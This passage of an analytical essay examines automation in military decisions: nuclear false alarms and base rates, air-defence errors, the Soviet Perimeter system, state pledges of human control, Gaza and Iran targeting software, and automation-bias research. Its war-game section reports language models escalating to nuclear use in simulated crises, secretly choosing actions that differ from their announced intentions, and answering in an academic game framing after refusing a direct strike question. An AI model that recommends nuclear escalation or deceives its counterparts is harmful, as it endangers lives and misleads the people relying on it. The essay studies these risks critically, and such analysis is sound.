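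In 1979 and 1980 the officers had good evidence for doubting their screens, because the computer faults did not affect the sensors. Petrov had to rely mostly on his idea of what a real attack would look like. A computer rule based on his reasoning, such as treating a small raid as an error, would have made the 1979 alarm look more credible, because those screens showed the massive attack that planners expected.

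### How much one alarm is worth

Petrov was also right to start from a strong presumption against an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and the warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without one. The figures are invented, but they describe a very good system, with one false alarm about every three years.

In a million days there would be about ten attacks. The system would detect 9.9 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000), or about 1%. As with the cardiac arrest alarms in Copenhagen, the low base rate makes most alarms false.

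A second warning system with the same error rates helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first system's. The table shows how the chance that an attack is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand.

| Chance of attack that day | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% |

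The last column depends on the alarms being independent. Three command posts showed the attack in November 1979, but they all got it from the same computer, so they counted as one alarm.

The bottom row is more worrying. Officers who think war is likely should believe an alarm that they would rightly dismiss in a quiet year. If they wrongly think the other side intends to attack, they will trust a false alarm too much during a crisis, when a mistake is most dangerous. The false alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, because both sides move forces and operators work under strain. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack on a given day, and faster computers will not help anyone find out.

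The threshold for acting, *F* / (*F* + *M*), also depends on the action. Sending crews to their bombers does little harm if the alarm is false, and commanders can reverse it, so a 1% chance of attack may well justify it. They can even recall bombers in flight, but they can't recall a ballistic missile. Launching one on a 1% chance would make sense only if failing to launch in a real attack were more than 99 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

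The real American system raised far more low-level alarms than the invented one. Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported in 1980 that officers had evaluated roughly 150 possible threats in 18 months, or about two a week. People dismissed almost all of them without serious consequence, which is encouraging, but practice at dismissing alarms can make officers slow to believe a real one.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

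Commanders who expect missiles to hit their ship or base within a minute or two have time for few further checks. Speed is therefore a stronger reason to automate local air defence than nuclear launch. Air defence has also produced fatal errors, not all of which started with the machine.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used, and the ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter coming to attack. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers authorised his crew to fire two missiles.

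Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators compared the crew's accounts with the recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing and had received its civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. One of them had also seen a military code, but he had left his equipment pointed at the airport at Bandar Abbas, and the code probably came from a different aircraft there. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread good data.

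That makes it mainly human error, but the design contributed. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to read its altitude off a small screen more than once and compare the numbers. More automated analysis might have saved the airliner, either by displaying the trend or by warning the captain that the reports contradicted the system's own data.

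In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, made the opposite kind of mistake. On 23 March a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's crew lacked the communications that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

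On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) reports that a commander ordered the launchers made ready, intending to hold fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they were ready. On that account, the machine made the classification error, but people had chosen the mode and misunderstood what the order would do.

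The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system had performed well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which leave people very little time to react. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had been taught to trust the software. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it does not flag. With some 41,000 allied flights and 60 Patriot units, a battery might observe a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions, so even a tiny error rate would lead to some terrible mistakes. The board wanted operators to have more control and a better picture of the airspace.

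### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

When an alarm sounds, a leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a nuclear war may lose the ability to retaliate if he waits for proof, but may start the war by mistake if he fires. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often nicknamed the Dead Hand, which its defenders see as a way to avoid this dilemma.

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from interviews with people who worked on it, above all the former Soviet officer Valery Yarynich, and the details remain uncertain. In the usual account it works like this:

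1. The leadership switches the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. If they find such signs, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the military leadership.
4. If it cannot, the authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decide to act, they launch command rockets, which fly over the country and radio the order to fire to the remaining missiles.

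Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter without officers, but on this account the leadership did not adopt it. The officers kept in the loop would have been cut off from their superiors, with very little information, and presumably would have been strongly expected to comply.

Yarynich argued that the system made an accidental war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed can wait out an ambiguous alarm. The base-rate calculation gives his argument some support. An actual nuclear explosion is far better evidence of an attack than a satellite signal, so a system that waits for explosions should make fewer mistakes than a leader who fires on warning.

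The argument works only if the leader trusts the system enough to wait, and nobody can test that without a war. Perimeter also has no good way to handle an accidental explosion, a single unauthorised strike, or an attack by a different country, if communications fail at the same time. Because the Soviet Union kept the system secret, it could still reassure the Soviet leadership but could not deter anyone else.

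An automatic system that the other side knows about might deter better. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when automation has reduced human control over it. Reduced control is also dangerous, because it leaves a government less able to stop after an error. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) nevertheless applied Forrester's argument to a much larger decision, proposing that the United States build an automated response system because new missiles were leaving the president too little time to decide.

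### Measures that buy time

Lowther and McGiffin treat the shortage of time as given, but a government can also try to make the decision less urgent. In the threshold formula, *M* is the harm of not firing in a real attack. If most of a country's missiles would be destroyed on the ground, waiting could mean losing the ability to retaliate. If enough of them are on submarines at sea, the country can retaliate hours or days later, so *M* is much smaller and the threshold for firing on a warning rises. This achieves what Yarynich wanted from Perimeter without relying on a machine to recognise a nuclear war.

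Countries can also lower alert levels so that they cannot launch nuclear weapons quickly. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off round-the-clock alert. Britain has for decades kept its patrolling submarine at several days' notice to fire. China traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, although the Pentagon believes that it is now moving part of its force towards launching on warning.

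Critics reply that lower alert levels could make a crisis worse. If both sides have taken their missiles off alert, the first to put them back may seem to be preparing an attack, and the other may rush to catch up. This objection is serious for missiles that an enemy could destroy in their silos, but weaker for those on submarines that the enemy cannot find.

AI could weaken that reply. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, warns that software able to track submarines and mobile launchers reliably would undermine confidence in a second strike. If that happened, faster analysis by one side would leave the other with less time to respond and more reason to automate its response. But he describes a possibility, and finding submarines in the ocean remains very hard.

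### Promises of human control in 2026

No government openly supports letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment to human control, and only Israel and North Korea have not. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements, and their wording differs in ways that matter:

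- **United States.** In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop in all cases, both for informing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use and for executing them.
- **China.** Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A Chinese white paper of November 2025 added that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that the relevant weapons must be under human control.
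- **Russia.** Its 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference gives human judgement a decisive role, with strict oversight by the top leadership. But Russia opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, on the ground that the law does not define it.
- **Britain and France.** They joined the United States in 2022 in promising human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.
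- **India and Pakistan.** India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has said that it supports the principle.

The American, British and French promises cover the information a leader receives as well as the final decision. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the final decision, so a state could comply with it while leaving software to do all the work of detecting an attack and drafting the response. There are no agreed definitions and no way to check compliance. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" concerns a person who selects and authorises targets, and it is unclear what it would require of a warning system.

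Humans were in control during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and they still had to work out whether the warnings on their screens were real. A promise of human control rules out a fully automatic Perimeter, but a president could still believe a false alarm.

Sources disagree about how much AI the nuclear states are adding. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any of them intended to put it directly into nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought it would almost certainly enter the systems around them, such as intelligence sensors and conventional weapons. The US Air Force alone has over 100 nuclear command systems, and many others feed into them, so leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were told. A year later Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian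 militaries were racing to put AI into both conventional and nuclear command. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, and his editorial names no particular system. The plans may have changed in that year, but his claim is not enough to show that AI already helps to produce nuclear warnings.

The military case for adding AI is still largely about speed. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, track forces more consistently and help to verify arms agreements. If software sorts sensor data in one minute instead of four, a president gains three minutes to think, unless planners then expect an answer three minutes sooner.

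Shanahan mainly objects that errors may spread between connected systems and that people under pressure will believe them. He wants intelligence staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Kimball wants independent audits, automated "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation, and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The last proposal seems more useful than another general promise to keep a human in the loop, because it addresses the shortage of time itself.

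### War games with language models

Shanahan considers large language models, the technology behind chatbots, an underestimated risk because analysts could use them far from any launch system and the output could still influence what a leader is told. Several researchers have therefore tested such models in simulated crises.

The study that drew the most attention is by Payne, of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions, described in words,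 ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities. Actions at the nuclear levels carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that escalated them by one to three steps.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower nuclear option that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

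GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between scenarios. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games but in all eight of its games with a deadline. A developer who tested it only without a deadline would have greatly overestimated its restraint.

The 95% figure may include a game or two in which no weapon was used, because it counts any action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of the options above that level are threats or preparations to attack cities. A more important problem is that the rules favoured escalation. The player who chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. The models did not see the numbers behind the options, but they could see how the territory moved. Players in one of the deadline scenarios were also told that failure to strike first meant "certain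 destruction", so it is not surprising that they became more aggressive. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. He also did not have people play the same game for comparison.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and simpler test. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then put each one to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

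GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap. Part of the gap arises because each game gives players many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, and if each player used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns, independently of what had happened before, nearly half of such games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the extreme scenarios and the way each player responds to the other's escalation. Payne's design captures the series of moves in a real crisis, which single questions miss. But his percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

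Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often contradicted themselves. A model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be very different. Answers also varied by country. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, because the two countries have different nuclear policies. The test used only English and did not compare the models' answers with human ones.

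*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game for nine models in which only one side has nuclear weapons and wins by using them. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the strike was a move in an academic game. Refusals in ordinary use are therefore weak evidence of what a model will recommend in a planning exercise.

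The newest models Payne tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the newest that Jensen and colleagues tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers some later models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, in a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight of its models escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion, and appeals to norms strongly reduced escalation. But its most extreme actions were military posturing and leaving the alliance, so its results don't cover nuclear use. None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, and the models already tested differed so much that it is unsafe to assume these would behave in the same way.

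## Human approval of targets chosen by software

As far as outsiders know, language models have advised on nuclear strikes only in games and tests. Several armies already use software that proposes targets for conventional strikes, and they usually defend it by saying that a person approves every strike. The protection this approval provides depends on what information the person can see and how long they have to review it.

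Weizenbaum wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that officers in the Vietnam War let computers choose which hamlets to bomb, with no idea of what went on inside the machines. One system of the period, the Hamlet Evaluation System, used monthly questionnaires to grade more than 12,000 hamlets on how firmly the South Vietnamese government controlled them. American advisers filled in the answers, and one adviser might cover dozens of hamlets that he seldom visited. The computer combined his guesses into a printed grade that looked much more reliable than the guesses were.

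### From data to approval

A modern system that searches for people works roughly like this:

1. Commanders decide who counts as a target, for example any member of an armed group or only those who fight.
2. Analysts give the software examples of known targets, along with data on everyone it is to search, such as phone records, contacts and photographs.
3. The software works out which features the known targets share, and scores each person by how closely they match.
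4. Someone sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on a list.
5. Software or staff rank the list, match each target with a weapon and estimate how many civilians a strike would kill.
6. An officer approves or rejects the target.

The approving officer works from decisions that other people made earlier. If commanders define fighters loosely enough to include policemen, policemen will get high scores, and nothing on the officer's screen will look wrong. To catch this mistake, the officer has to go back to the evidence from step 2, which takes time.

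Systems that search for buildings can be simpler, because a military installation may already be in a database. The software then retrieves an entry instead of predicting anything, and the approval depends mostly on whether that entry is still accurate.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the two main investigations of Israel's targeting software in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (2023) covers the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and *Lavender* (2024) covers a system that proposes people.

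The Israeli army has spoken openly about the Gospel, its software for finding targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the software found 100 a day.

Lavender is far more disputed. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it listed as many as 37,000 suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. The officers said the army then let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the data behind each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, handled dozens a day and added only a "stamp of approval". He mostly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no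 women in their fighting units.

The officers also said that Lavender's typical mistakes were marking people who shared a name with a militant, relatives of militants, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. When the army defined a militant more broadly, Lavender marked many police and civil defence workers. Other software alerted the officers when a marked man had entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him. They said that the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant and, at times, more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

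The army denied most of this. It said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The first denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk by a data science chief from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described software that started from known members of a group and ranked other people by how closely they resembled those members, though he also said that intelligence officers made the decisions. The dispute over checking is harder to settle, because the army could have a rule requiring independent examination and officers could still skip it under pressure. The New York Times's *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024) supports another part of the testimony, describing an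 order of 7 October 2023 that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The claimed error rate has the weakest support, since it comes from officers' memories of an internal check that the army has not published.

### What twenty seconds allows

In 20 seconds, a person reading 240 words a minute can read 80 words. A careful reviewer would want to know whether this is the right man or someone with the same name, whether he still uses the phone, what evidence there is that he is a fighter, whether he is where the software places him, and who is with him. Twenty seconds allows four seconds for each question, which is too short to listen to an intercepted call.

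Checking that the target is a man catches few mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong. By the officers' account, the people typically listed by mistake were mostly men, so perhaps ten of the 100 are women. If the reviewer removes those ten, 90 of the remaining 990 names are still wrong, and the error rate has fallen only from 10% to 9.1%.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, the list would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers could finish in 39 working days. That is slow for an army at war, but possible. Even with a list this long, the army could have spent more than 20 seconds on each name if it had assigned more reviewers or struck more slowly.

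A 10% error rate would mean that the software wrongly marked 3,700 people for death. That is only about one in 600 of the non-militants among Gaza's roughly 2.3 million people. As with nuclear warnings, the base rate is low, so even a small rate of false positives would produce many errors relative to the number of correct identifications.

The figure of 3,700 also includes only mistakes about who was a militant. If an officer approved a strike on a correctly identified militant at home with his family, it was not counted as an error, however many family members died.

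### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used targeting software on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, describes Maven as software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and is used after the first intelligence is gathered and before the later reviews. Staff once took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

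On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that there is no final count.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base by 2017 and had a football pitch and play markings by 2018, but American databases still listed it as a military facility. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but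 nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

Maven's role in the strike is less clear. Centcom used it in the campaign, and its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that AI helped staff process information while humans kept the final say. Further details come from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. They told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Centcom staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Why the staff expected this is unclear. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

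Nobody has shown that software chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

There is less evidence about Claude, the language model made by Anthropic. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets by importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. It gives no source for this and does not say what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab site. A commentary in War on the Rocks also says that Maven ran Claude during the war. Claude was probably part of the system, but that does not show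 whether it affected this strike.

The same Military Times article quotes older Pentagon figures in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures have little bearing on Minab, where the false classification came from a human-made database and not from software misreading an image, so former officials blamed people rather than AI.

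United Nations investigators took a harsher view in September 2026, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and concluding that the school building was the intended point of impact. According to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the investigators said the United States had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there and failed to verify it. The old database entry and a false report about a commander may both have contributed. Checking a current map should have raised doubts in either case. The State Department rejected the investigators' findings.

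The Pentagon's report on the school strike might settle some of this. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that in October officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, still described the cause of the strike as unexplained.

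### Whether speed explains the mistake

The commentary in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is the average interval between strikes, but each review can take longer because many people can review targets at the same time. Staff can also review fixed sites, such as the school, which had its own website, before a war starts. If checking a site against recent images and public maps takes five minutes, checking 1,000 sites takes 83 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for ten analysts.

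Centcom therefore seems to have lacked checks more than time. The White House had demanded an overwhelming first attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Their review was not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the error.

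The Pentagon has responded partly by adding more software. Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Centcom has also tightened its procedures. Automating these checks is sensible, since comparing a database entry with a public map is dull work that people skip when they are busy. But some staff had wrongly expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the strike. Now that it does flag some, they have more reason to stop checking for themselves, and the next mistake may be one that the new functions do not cover.

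### Whether reviewers correct machines

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Psychologists have tested this for decades, mostly outside the armed forces.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid noticed it about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

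If approving officers did no better than those students, they would catch 35 of the 100 wrong names in a list of 1,000. If they rejected no correct names, 65 of the remaining 965 would still be wrong, or 6.7%. To cut the error rate to 1%, they would have to catch 91 of the 100.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or to the enemy. Participants gave a first answer. Some then saw advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied how thoroughly tested they said the system or analyst was.

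People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make automation bias worse. But the participants were members of the public who weren't trained in the task, and no lives were at stake. Professional officers could be more careful, or more used to accepting the system's recommendations.

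*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, comes closer to target approval. In two experiments, several hundred participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot gave them an opinion generated at random. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell considerably. The test was hard by design, and people who are unsure have some reason to listen to advice, but the participants had no way to find out that the robot's advice was random.

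Reviewers can also err by rejecting good advice. In Copenhagen, dispatchers could ignore correct alarms about cardiac arrests, and seeing the alarms did not clearly help them. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better.

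An army adopts targeting software partly because it expects the software to outperform its analysts, but adding a human reviewer tends to lower accuracy when the software is better than the reviewer. This is a problem for the usual defence of such software, that a person approves each target. A reviewer helps most when they know something the software does not. The analyst who spotted the school in 2019 had such knowledge but had no way to get it into the targeting database.

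In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because agencies can point to the person in charge. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

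Secrecy makes public review difficult for an army, but the army could still gather the evidence Green demands. It could add targets it knows to be wrong to the approval queue, with safeguards against striking them, and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-ray display. If reviewers approved most of the false targets, the army would know that their approval was not a reliable check on the software.

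Green's criticism shows that the presence of a reviewer is poor evidence that a system is safe, but it is not a reason for an army to drop the reviewer. Even the students in the flight task rejected about a third of the wrong instructions. If reviewers caught the same share of the people wrongly put on a target list, they would spare many lives.

### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, gave a second reason for suspicion in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if the operator had little control, and so protects the system and its designers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

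One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made the accident worse. They received much of the early blame, although the panel had misled them.

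Elish's moral crumple zone differs from the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral crumple zone, the wrong person is blamed, or one person is blamed too much. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds could easily be blamed this way, because the army can say that a human decided, while the officer can explain little about why the software proposed the target.

Minab has not followed the pattern so far, because no individual has publicly taken the blame. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Centcom, said that a commander would ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". American doctrine also makes commanders answerable for the decision to strike. Holding commanders responsible avoids blaming the most junior person. But a commander who approved hundreds of targets relied on a database that another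 agency maintained and on a staff that the defense secretary had cut. Blaming only the commander would understate the responsibility of the agency and the secretary.

### The case for letting machines choose

Some researchers think that the human is the weaker part of the system. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument for this view in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot can hold fire until it is surer of a target because it need not fear for its life, that it does not get angry or want revenge, and that it can combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier can. Arkin proposed a component that would block any shot that broke rules written in advance. He asked whether machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and did not expect them to behave perfectly.

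He had evidence that soldiers' own conduct was a low standard to meet. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to needlessly damaging property or to hitting or kicking a non-combatant.

Human judgement also fails without malice. In August 2021 American analysts watched a car in Kabul for hours, mistook an aid worker for a bomber and launched a drone strike that killed ten civilians. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

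Ramos still opposes letting machines decide, though he accepts that software which flagged contradictions might have prevented his mistake, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify. In a street, he argues, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and a computer compares patterns without understanding any of this. His own experience counts against his argument, since he had every advantage and still chose wrongly. But his distinction between environments is good and fits what wartime engineers have found. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets on his front because they are camouflaged. He still wants more autonomy, though every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet leaves the final strike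 to an operator.

Consistency is also a risk, because when an army uses one model to judge all targets, a fault in the model affects every target of the same kind, whereas one soldier's odd idea of what a fighter looks like affects only that soldier's decisions. The model's fault is easier to correct once somebody finds it, since one update fixes every copy, but many people may die before then.

Software that feels no anger can still carry out the decisions of angry people. One officer Abraham interviewed said that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, which is Arkin's argument. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." According to the officers, commanders decided how many civilians could die with each militant and how high a score was enough, in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October. The software's lack of anger did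 nothing to moderate those choices. Software also cannot refuse an unlawful order, as soldiers sometimes do.

My own favourite objection would be empty if machines only replaced existing decisions, but they also multiply them.

 

Kochavi's figures imply about 730 times as many targets as before. Suppose analysts find 50 targets a year and get 10% wrong, while software finds 36,500 and gets 1% wrong. The analysts would make five mistakes a year and the software would make 365. Arkin could answer that precise targeting may end a war sooner or replace cruder bombing that would have killed more people. That may be true of some wars, but an army has to show it for the war in question, and a lower error rate per target is not enough to do that.

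### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 their group of experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

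Much of the argument has been about how to describe the human role. Drafts from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States has long preferred to refer only to judgement, as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does. A commander who carefully decides to release a weapon over an area has used judgement, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards. Control suggests that someone can still intervene, or has at least limited where and for how long the weapon operates.

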